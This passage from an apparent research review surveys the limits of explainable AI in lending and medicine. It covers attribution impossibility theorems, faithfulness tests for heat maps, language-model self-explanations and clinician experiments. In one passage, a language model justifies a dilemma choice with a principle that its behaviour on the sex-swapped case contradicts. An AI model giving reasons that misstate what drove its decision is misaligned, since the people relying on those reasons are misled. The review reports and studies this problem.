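A bank can extend an ordinary counterfactual to nearby levels of debt by disclosing two more facts. Suppose the predicted risk at the suggested level of debt is 17%, and the prediction can never change by more than 1.5 percentage points per £1,000 of debt. If nothing else about the applicant changes, the predicted risk stays below 20% for any debt less than £2,000 away from the suggested level.

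The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact input value with the applicant. A tree of unlimited depth can put every other customer in a compartment too small to contain any such case, so it can give those customers any predictions without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A tree with at most K levels has at most 2ᴷ compartments, so it cannot do this once there are too many customers. The proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that two customers almost never share an exact value. Loan files also contain yes-or-no entries that thousands of customers share, and the result does not apply directly to those.

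If one explanation is uninformative in this sense, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules do not overlap). A validator who averages SHAP values over thousands of loans therefore cannot rule out any pattern of predictions from those averages alone.

These theorems concern what a reader can deduce with certainty, which is a strict standard. If the model could be any differentiable function, a million of its past predictions would not let anyone deduce the next one either. Validators still learn a great deal from test samples because they can use statistics to draw conclusions that are probably right. Günther and colleagues leave such conclusions to future work and accept that explanations can help people explore data and find bugs. Their results cover tabular data such as loan files, but not images or text.

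### Questions that feature attributions cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines specific questions a reader might ask. It considers attribution methods that, like SHAP, meet two conditions. They divide the whole gap between the prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, and when inputs do not interact, each input's share depends only on that input.

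Suppose a reader sees debt's share and wants to know whether the predicted risk rises or falls with debt near the applicant's current level. Let p be the reader's lowest chance of answering correctly across models in which the risk rises, and q the lowest chance across models in which it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1, so no way of reading the share is reliably better than guessing.

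A model whose only input is debt shows why. SHAP gives debt the whole difference between the applicant's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose two such models both predict a 34% risk for this applicant and average 24% over all applicants. SHAP gives debt 10 percentage points in both, even though slightly more debt would raise this applicant's predicted risk in one model and lower it in the other. The averages can still be equal because differences at other debt levels offset the differences near the applicant's.

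The theorem assumes that some people in the comparison group have debt outside the range in question, and that the model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second assumption, but linear models do not.

The same limit applies when a reader asks whether an input matters at all. If a radiologist sees that a watermark on an X-ray has a share of zero, this does not prove that the watermark has no effect on the predicted probability of disease. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

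Bilodeau and colleagues also examined how common the bad cases in their worst-case theorem are. For a simple family of one-input curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. In most of their experiments on real data, SHAP also performed close to random guessing, though LIME and gradients did better on some tabular datasets.

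Anyone who can run the model can test it more directly by changing the input and looking at the result. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of more than 1% with over 90% probability and never report an effect that isn't there. This assumes that the output can change no faster than the pixels do. For a single pixel, their formula gives a 92% probability of detection after five runs. A loan officer with access to the bank's model can rerun an application with less debt and see the new risk, but an applicant who receives only a list of shares can't.

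Estimating the shares can lose information too. *The Query Channel* (2026) treats the partly masked inputs that LIME and SHAP software feed to a model as a communication channel with limited capacity. There are 27,405 ways to choose four main factors out of 30, so identifying the right four takes about 14.7 bits. If each run of the model supplied at most 0.1 bits, 100 runs would supply at most 10 bits, so no method could reliably identify the four factors, even if a correct short explanation existed.

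Attributions can be inaccurate even when the model is simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail on very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs, and that a joint attribution to the whole group can work.

### Adding the missing guarantees

In a second paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also supply a card stating which conclusions it supports. They trained a decision tree on German credit data and wrote an explanation card for a refused applicant who had no savings. On the card, they advise the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks. They add that a larger sum would also work, that the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account, and that a new job or another dependant could change the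 decision. An applicant who saw only the advice might have opened the account.

In Günther and colleagues' medical example, a model predicts heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22, and a 53-year-old's is zero. A doctor can't infer from this that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, because ageing can also change the SHAP values of the patient's other inputs. For one patient, they found that the predicted risk fell as they raised the age in the model, although SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients. Their card adds two lines that mark the largest and smallest changes in prediction when age varies among the 50 most similar patients. If the lines are far apart, the doctor knows not to make that inference.

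Only someone with access to the model can produce these guarantees, so with the cards the provider does work that the reader would otherwise have to do. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers meet Article 13 of the EU AI Act. Some cards will show that an explanation supports no useful conclusion.

### What an explanation is worth to a decision

A reader can learn something true about a model without making better decisions. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and staff always follow it when they see no explanation. If seeing an explanation leads them to override the model in half of the 20 wrong cases and 5% of the 80 right ones, they correct 10 decisions and spoil 4, so accuracy rises to 86%. If it leads them to override a quarter of each group, they correct 5 and spoil 20, so accuracy falls to 65%.

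In general, if a model has accuracy a and staff override a share w of its wrong outputs and a share r of its right ones, accuracy becomes a + w(1 − a) − ra. Overrides raise accuracy only if w/r is greater than a/(1 − a). At 80% accuracy, staff must be more than four times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, and at 95%, more than nineteen times. An explanation therefore has to make staff more selective when the model is more accurate. The result also depends on how much harm each error does. In the first case, if overriding a right output did three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good, the explanation would be harmful even though it raised accuracy.

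*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the average payoff of people who have it minus that of people who have the same case and prediction but not the explanation. If the staff in the example would have reached 84% using their own judgement, the value of the better explanation is 2 points instead of 6.

They also calculate the possible gain before anyone runs an experiment. Their benchmark is an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of evidence and outcome occurs. The theoretic value is what this decision-maker gains by seeing the individual case instead of only the overall frequencies. The human-complementary value is the part of the available information that people's unaided decisions do not already reflect.

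An explanation does not help an ideal decision-maker judge whether a patient is ill or a borrower will repay. Software computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, and an ideal decision-maker already makes perfect use of both. This doesn't contradict the theorems about informativeness, which concern what a reader learns about the model. Explanations can help with judgments about patients and borrowers only because real people do not extract everything from the evidence they have.

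Guo and colleagues illustrate the measures with chest X-ray data and a hypothetical decision about whether to do a biopsy. The decision scores 1 if a biopsy finds disease, 0 if a biopsy finds none, and 0.5 if the doctor skips it. Seeing the individual case was worth about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only how often disease occurs. On their own, LIME and SHAP provided less of that value than examples of similar patients did, and none of the explanations added much to the decisions that a program inferred from radiologists' reports.

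They then reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the margin of error overlaps LIME's, so most of the gain did not depend on highlighting the right words. Without explanations, participants captured only about a fifth of the available value, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

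In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, changed accuracy on book reviews by no more than 1 point. On beer reviews, explaining both possible answers lowered accuracy by 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that people's own decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. A pilot without explanations could have shown this in advance, and a hospital could run the same check before paying for an explanation feature.

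### The case for readable models

Rudin would avoid these problems by using models that people can read. Her main example of a model they cannot read is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error, and a reader of the score will not notice.

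A readable model also helps people use what they know from outside the database. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. With a readable model, they could see the omission and allow for it. Likewise, a loan officer who knows that an applicant has just found a better job could see that the model omits this and adjust for it. A counterfactual would not show the officer how much weight to give the new job.

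Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of this rule that puts the burden of proof on the deployer, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely qualify for deployment.

The theorems partly support her. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple. But a model that is "simple" in their theorems can be too large to read and still be regular enough for explanations to carry some information. For example, SHAP is informative for trees of at most 20 levels, and such a tree can have more than a million outcomes.

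How much less accurate a readable model is than an opaque one depends on the task. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports that, on data from the online lender Lending Club, a small readable model using only a few of the inputs performed comparably to an opaque model using all of them. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only by a limited amount.

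A bank can also constrain a complex model without making it fully readable, for example by requiring that more debt never lowers the predicted risk. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) used five public credit datasets to measure how much such constraints reduce the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repays. The reduction was usually below 0.2% on large datasets and reached about 2.9% on small ones with many constraints. With the debt constraint, the bank knows that less debt can never raise an applicant's predicted risk, which SHAP values alone could not establish.

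Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, argue against requiring lenders to use simple models. They analyse a regulator who cannot inspect a lender's whole model but can set conditions on a short description of it. They prove that requiring a model simple enough to be fully transparent is best only when the lender's aims differ greatly from the regulator's or when simple models lose little accuracy. Otherwise, the regulator does better to allow a complex model and examine the part where the lender's aims conflict with its own.

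They tested this on credit bureau data, with a model that used over 500 inputs. Without regulation, the lender approved non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. Restricting the lender to a simple model narrowed the gap by only 1 point and made predictions considerably worse. When the regulator instead set conditions on the inputs that best summarised the complex model overall, the gap fell to 0.9 points. It fell almost to zero when the regulator chose the inputs most closely related to differences between the groups.

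This is compatible with the impossibility results, because the regulator needed to control one average across many borrowers, not predict how the model would treat any particular person. It is weaker evidence against Rudin, because the simple model in the test was a linear regression on a few variables, whereas she recommends models that an algorithm has optimised to be both short and accurate. She has also criticised comparisons of modern opaque models with outdated readable ones. Her milder proposal is that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would supply the missing figures.

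## Tests of whether explanations match the model

A bank or hospital that keeps an opaque model can still test whether the explanations are faithful to it. Most tests need no human subjects. Researchers change the inputs, the model or the case and see whether the explanation fits the result. These tests are mostly indirect, so an unfaithful explanation can sometimes pass.

### Deleting the important inputs

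One common test deletes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. If a heat map is faithful, hiding the patches it ranks highest should lower the model's confidence faster than hiding random patches.

The result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted patches. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a model to sort breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free. They deleted 5% of the patches at a time and averaged the model's remaining confidence, so a lower score indicated a more faithful heat map. When they replaced the deleted patches with black ones, random deletion scored 0.355 and the heat maps scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the maps looked useless. When they made the model skip the deleted patches instead, random deletion scored 0.512 and the two best heat-map methods scored 0.336. Black patches don't resemble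 anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupted the model wherever they fell. The model classified only 57% of test scans correctly, but an explanation can still be faithful to an inaccurate model.

A credit model usually cannot skip an input, so a validator has to substitute another value. In the earlier example, SHAP compared the refused applicant with the average applicant and attributed 16 points to debt and 8 to credit history. Substituting average values one at a time also ranks debt first, because replacing debt lowers the risk more than replacing credit history does. The bank could instead compare the applicant with approved applicants.

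| Debt | Credit history | Predicted default risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants' | Approved applicants' | 6% |
| This applicant's | Approved applicants' | 12% |
| Approved applicants' | This applicant's | 13% |
| This applicant's | This applicant's | 34% |

Debt raises the risk by 6 points when added first and by 21 when added after credit history, so its share is ½(6+21) = 13.5 points. Credit history's share is ½(7+22) = 14.5 points. The leading reason has changed from debt to credit history, although the model and the applicant are the same.

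A deletion test can't show which ranking is right, because each ranking passes when the test uses the same comparison group. When approved applicants' values are substituted, replacing debt lowers the risk to 13% and replacing history lowers it to 12%, so history ranks first here too. Both rankings describe the model correctly but compare the applicant with different groups, and the commentary on Regulation B permits either group. If a lender doesn't record which group it used, a later reviewer who sees a different reason can't tell whether the model has changed.

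An older version of the test retrains the model on data without the deleted inputs, so that it isn't tested on gaps unlike its training data. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker and colleagues used this version in 2019 and found that several attribution methods did little better than random rankings. But the retrained model is a different model and may learn to use inputs that the original ignored.

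A test can also be too easy to pass. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested three kinds of heat map on 1,345 mammogram views that contained cancers. In 94% to 99% of views, deleting pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, lowered the classifier's score more than deleting them in the reverse order. A map could pass this test while missing much of what the classifier used, because its ranking only had to do better than the same ranking reversed.

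Vision-language models, a newer type of system, answer typed questions about an image. Their heat maps often show attention, which is how heavily the model weights each part of the image as it writes its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, hid small patches of chest X-rays one at a time and recorded how much each one affected the answer. In three versions of the medical model MedGemma and in the general model Qwen3-VL, patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less (correlations of −0.05 to −0.17). In LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, the correlation was +0.14, but that model gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image, so the image had almost no influence for a heat map to explain.

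On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. Attention therefore seems to have little relation, positive or negative, to what drives the answer. Hiding one patch at a time can understate evidence spread over many patches, such as an enlarged heart, but that limitation is not a reason for a radiologist to trust the attention map.

### Comparing heat maps with the disease

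A radiologist will naturally check whether a heat map covers the disease, which is a test of plausibility.

Heat maps often fail even this check. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network, the older kind of image model, and a transformer on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both classifiers at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from Stanford, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. When radiologists marked the same findings with a single point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

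In Jaheen's mammograms, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the cancer in 44% of cases in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Dense tissue can hide cancers, so the map was least accurate where radiologists most need help. About half the difference came from the mix of cases, mainly because the cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of tiny calcium specks. The rest was not statistically significant once Jaheen corrected for the number of tests. Painting over the cancer with surrounding tissue changed the classifiers' scores less in dense breasts, which shows that the classifiers relied less on the cancer there. Some of the maps that missed the cancer may therefore have correctly shown that the classifier was using other tissue.

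*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in brain scans. The classifier identified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the heat map's hottest pixel lay inside the tumour only 7% of the time. Earlier researchers had shown that a model can predict the tumour type in this dataset from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. A heat map that missed the tumour could therefore accurately show what the classifier had relied on, and a radiologist who dismissed such a map would overlook a problem with the classifier.

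The researchers also trained a second classifier to keep its heat maps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. Across all tumour types, the share of maps with their hottest pixel inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Faithfulness did not clearly improve. The new maps scored better when the researchers restored the hottest pixels to a blank image, worse when they deleted the hottest pixels, and the same when they deleted whole regions. The study used one dataset and one random seed, and faithfulness scores varied across the five groups of test patients, so the small differences could be due to chance. Even so, a vendor could truthfully advertise better overlap with tumours without having made its explanations more faithful.

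### Randomising the model

Some heat maps hardly depend on the model. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' learned weights with random numbers and found that several kinds of map barely changed, so those maps could not have reflected what the networks had learned.

Grad-CAM passes this test in the newer work. When Chapagai and colleagues randomised the final layer of their two classifiers, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 and −0.13). The test detects maps that only reproduce features of the image, but a map can depend on the learned weights and still highlight the wrong evidence.

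Passing also did not make the maps useful for catching errors. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image, and tested whether this separated correct alarms from false ones, as a radiologist might hope. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half with the highest model confidence cut that to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most chest-centred maps cut it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, selecting by the map gave a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every alarm (64.8% against 63.6%).

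Hospitals already have the model's confidence, so a heat map has to add information beyond that. The researchers used the original hospital's data to build error detectors with and without the heat-map measure. Adding the measure improved detection by at most 0.011 at any site, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Hanoi, it made the convolutional network's detector worse, because more concentrated maps were associated with slightly more errors at the original hospital but with fewer errors in Hanoi. But the measure is crude. It counts heat on the wrong part of the lung as being on the chest, while a radiologist might notice that the location is wrong.

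### Disagreement and instability

Another test compares two explanation methods on the same output. Chapagai and colleagues checked whether different methods gave high chest-concentration scores to the same cases. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP largely agreed (correlations of 0.66 to 0.79), while LIME agreed only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). For the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (0.51 to 0.62), while Grad-CAM agreed only weakly with either (0.08 to 0.22). A hospital therefore can't assume that two methods that agree on one product will agree on the next.

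When two explanation methods disagree, the disagreement does not show which is wrong, and both may be right about different comparisons, as in the loan example. Methods that agree may still be wrong, since two methods that fill gaps in the same way can share the same error.

Validators can also repeat an explanation after a small change to the input, or after no change. Because LIME alters its copies of a case at random, running it twice on the same loan application can produce different shares. A bank could rerun its software on a few hundred refusals and count how often the leading reason changes. Ye and Chen (2025), in *Unlocking the Black Box*, make consistency across similar cases one of five criteria for explaining credit models. They applied SHAP and LIME to data from the online lender Prosper but did not measure how stable or faithful the explanations were, so their results do not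 show how often a bank's reasons would change.

Stability is a poor measure of faithfulness. A heat map can be perfectly stable even if it does not depend on the model's weights. If a model's predicted risk jumps from 14% to 34% when debt passes £15,000, a faithful explanation should differ between debts of £14,900 and £15,100. Poolpol and colleagues also review research showing that explanations can be made misleading on purpose.

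### Comparing written reasons with a known model

Researchers can test explanations more directly on a model simple enough that they know how it makes its predictions. Logistic regression, for example, multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so researchers can calculate each input's contribution exactly. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression and a more complex tree-based model on 39,239 loans from LendingClub. They asked three language models to rank the factors behind 500 predictions.

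When the prompt supplied the correct ranking, the language models made an error in only one of 3,000 answers, changing "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a factor's name. But the answers were only lists, so the test did not show whether a language model writing a letter to a customer would also correctly say if each factor counted for or against the customer.

In the harder task, the language models received the applicant's data, the predicted risk and whether the loan was repaid, but no ranking. They had to name the four most important of 24 factors. The table shows the average share of the four they got right, with and without two worked examples in the prompt. Picking at random would get 17%.

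| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Tree-based model, no examples | Tree-based model, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 20% | 52% | 21% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6% | 42% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 18% | 10% | 20% |

Without examples, two of the language models did worse than chance on the logistic regression. Geng and colleagues suspect that they relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. Such reasons would sound sensible to a loan officer, but a notice giving them could be inaccurate and so breach Regulation B. With examples, the best result was about two correct reasons out of four.

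Newer language models might do better, but knowing more about credit would not show them what this particular model had computed. The reference ranking for the tree-based model came from SHAP, so those columns measure agreement with another post-hoc method. Even the exact contributions of a logistic regression are relative to a baseline, here an applicant whose inputs are all zero. A method that does well on a simple model may fail on a complex one, where inputs interact.

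### Predicting the answer to an altered case

A language model that explains its own answer might have some access to how it reached that answer. One test is whether the explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. If a model calls a patient healthy and cites her age, an observer should be able to predict whether it would still call her healthy if she were older.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models, using 7,000 pairs of similar cases about heart disease, diabetes, income and other subjects. Five other language models acted as observers. They saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to a second that differed in at most two or so features, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the observers' accuracy without and with the explanation, the score is

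(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that comes from the explanation. For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%.

Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%, but explanations by unrelated models helped almost as much. The GPT-5 family's own explanations scored 35.9%, while explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer scored 31.7%. Those other models had no access to the GPT-5 models' reasoning, so most of the benefit came from a plausible account of how one might decide such a case. Across the five families tested, self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models, which is evidence of a little self-knowledge.

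Some explanations were badly misleading. In roughly 6% to 9% of cases for the larger models, and up to 15% for the smallest, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. A loan officer or doctor who reads a single explanation cannot tell whether it is badly misleading.

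The overall findings held when the observers read the models' step-by-step reasoning instead of their finished explanations. This is compatible with Afolabi and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that deleting a single step from a medical model's reasoning usually left its answer unchanged, because a text can help predict a model's behaviour without being the computation that produced it. The prediction test covers only cases close to the original, and it provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it has an incentive to hide its reasons.

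People may gain less from explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% and their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time. GPT-4 is an old model and the questions were not about medicine or lending, but a large rise in confidence with little rise in accuracy would concern anyone who relies on staff to catch a model's errors.

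### Deriving the decision from the reasons

One way to address unfaithful explanations is to make the decision depend on the stated reasons. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies this idea to software that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial.

The researchers first tested ordinary language-model systems. They took patients whom a system had rejected, edited each record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and ran the system again. The decision changed in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases, depending on the system. In the rest, the system would still have rejected a patient who had resolved every stated obstacle. Faulty edits explain some of these failures, since a clinician who checked a sample judged only about 80% of the edits valid.

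Their alternative, VERDICT, divides the work between a language model and a logic solver, a program that works out whether a set of conditions can all hold at once:

1. The language model translates the trial's entry criteria and the patient's record into formal conditions.
2. It marks each condition as found in the record, filled in by a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.
3. The solver decides whether the patient can meet the criteria, and lists what it had to assume about unresolved conditions.
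4. The solver finds the smallest set of conditions whose change would reverse the decision.
5. The language model writes all this up for the clinician.

Changing the listed conditions always reverses VERDICT's decision, because the solver derives the decision and the list from the same formal conditions. This mathematical guarantee does not cover the translation into formal conditions or the final write-up. If the language model extracts the wrong value from a blood test, the solver will apply valid logic to that wrong value, but the clinician can see the value, correct it and rerun the decision.

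This did not reduce accuracy. On 552 pairs of patients and trials, VERDICT was right 90.2% of the time with GPT-4.1, against 87.9% for the best competing system. On a second set of 363 pairs, it made 59 errors with GPT-5-mini. The researchers traced 31 of them to the way it filled in missing information and only 10 to mistranslation. A clinician who compared explanations without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's in 13 of 16 cases against one competitor, with three ties, and in 11 of 16 against another, with two ties. Only one clinician made these comparisons, and the patient records were synthetic and much tidier than a hospital's. In addition, the answers used to score the first set came from a panel of language models.

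A faithful explanation can still reveal very little. VERDICT classified a 65-year-old man as eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung. The decisive reason was that he was over 18, and the system listed a dozen other items to confirm in person, including whether a scan had shown a clot. A clinician could see from this how little the decision was based on, which a more fluent explanation might have hidden.

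VERDICT suits decisions that follow written criteria. A lender could use something similar for a rule such as a minimum income, and the reason for a refusal would be the rule the applicant failed. A model that learned to predict loan defaults from past loans has no written criteria to translate, so a lender that uses one must still choose between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation.

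## Experiments with clinicians shown heat maps and lists of factors

Even a faithful explanation is of little use to clinicians if it doesn't improve their decisions. The clearest experiments compare decisions made with AI advice alone to decisions made with the same advice and an explanation, and report results separately for cases in which the advice is wrong. If researchers randomly assign clinicians to the two groups, the explanation is the only systematic difference between them.

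Many experiments also include cases without AI, which show whether the advice was worth having in the first place.

### Noticing that the advice is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

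The clinicians first read two cases without AI and then six with it. The advice came from a reasonably accurate model in three of the six, and in the other three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia when a patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly chose about half the clinicians to see heat maps along with the advice.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how much the advice raised or lowered their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

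| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did about 2 points better than those who did not, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have reversed anywhere from none to more than half of the drop in performance caused by the biased models.

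These heat maps did expose the fault. One biased model was predicting age, and its map highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told the hospital doctors' news publication The Hospitalist that her team had considered such maps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model. But accuracy fell, mainly because clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have.

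Jabbour's explanation, in the University of Michigan account, is that clinicians have to understand both what heat maps are meant to show and what a particular one shows. The participants were not radiologists, and some may have taken the colours as a rough guide to where the disease was. They would then have seen colour on the collarbones as imprecision rather than as evidence that the model was using the wrong information.

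Specialists doing a narrower task did not get much more from heat maps. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, most of them trainees, to grade brain tumours called gliomas on 25 MRI scans. The choice was between glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, and a lower grade. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, then could change it after seeing the model's grade and again after seeing a heat map. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and picked the one most faithful to the model.

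The doctors averaged 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% when they saw the model's grade, and 88.5% when they also saw the heat map. The increase with the grade was statistically significant, but the further increase with the heat map was not. The model alone was 88% accurate, so doctors with heat maps did not reliably outperform it.

Jin and colleagues also counted how often the doctors changed their grades. The doctors made 89 decisions about the three scans that the model had misgraded. They gave the wrong grade 39 times on their own, 47 times after seeing the model's grade, and 46 times after also seeing the heat map, which led them to correct three errors and make two new ones. Across all 25 scans, they changed 44 of 759 decisions after seeing the model's grade but only 13 after seeing the heat map, nine for the better and four for the worse.

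In interviews and written comments, doctors complained that the maps showed a location but not what the model had found there or why it mattered. One wondered whether a coloured patch marked dead tissue inside the tumour, and could not see why the map left out a larger area of dead tissue nearby. The doctors also rated how well each map matched their clinical judgement. One map scored 6.65 out of 10 although the model had graded the tumour wrongly, and another scored 3.13 although the grade was correct. A doctor who trusted the model's grade only when the map looked plausible would have been misled in both cases. Jin and colleagues picked these examples as illustrations, so the scores do not show how common such mismatches are.

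The order of the steps may have reduced the effect of the heat maps. Doctors had already answered twice by the time they saw a map, and they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate this reluctance from a failure of the maps.

### Accepting advice that is right

Heat maps improved radiologists' decisions in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 113 American radiologists, who had 13.5 years of experience on average, whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Seven of the X-rays did. They randomly assigned the radiologists to see either an AI score alone or the same score with a heat map.

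Because few of the X-rays had lesions, the main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on those without. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map. The 4.7-point difference has a standard error of 1.8 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a parallel experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. But the two groups of professionals improved in different ways.

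| Behaviour | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 72.4% | 82.1% | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Overruled the AI when it was wrong | 57.7% | 50.8% | 86.4% | 96.9% |

With heat maps, both the factory workers and the radiologists followed correct advice more often. The factory workers also overruled wrong advice more often, but the radiologists did so less often. In their discussion, Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit of heat maps to improvement on both counts, which their figures for radiologists do not support. The radiologists' figure for wrong advice is uncertain, however, because the AI misclassified only five of the 50 X-rays.

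Radiologists in both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the heat maps did not help them find more disease. The whole gain came from X-rays without lesions, where false alarms fell from about 32% to about 23%. That would spare patients unnecessary CT scans.

The heat maps may have helped because a lung lesion is small and in a specific place. Once radiologists know which area affected the score, they can examine it and decide for themselves. The score was also awkward to use, since 100 meant there was almost certainly no lesion and anything below 90 was suspicious, and the researchers did not tell the radiologists how accurate the AI was. A heat map gave them another reason to believe a reassuring score.

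The factory task made checking even easier, because the map coloured the places where a board differed from a faultless one, and workers had a picture of a faultless board beside it. When the researchers gave the same task to people recruited online who had no factory experience, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as for the factory staff. The benefit therefore did not depend much on professional knowledge.

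Senoner and colleagues suggest that heat maps added only 1.5 points to the benefit of an accurate model in the Michigan experiment because the clinicians also saw biased advice, which made them trust the AI less. This may be part of the reason, but those clinicians still trusted the biased models enough to lose 9 to 11 points of accuracy. The tasks also differed, since the Michigan clinicians had to combine an X-ray with a patient's history and test results. The radiologists never faced a model with a deliberate, systematic bias, so their results do not show that they would have noticed one.

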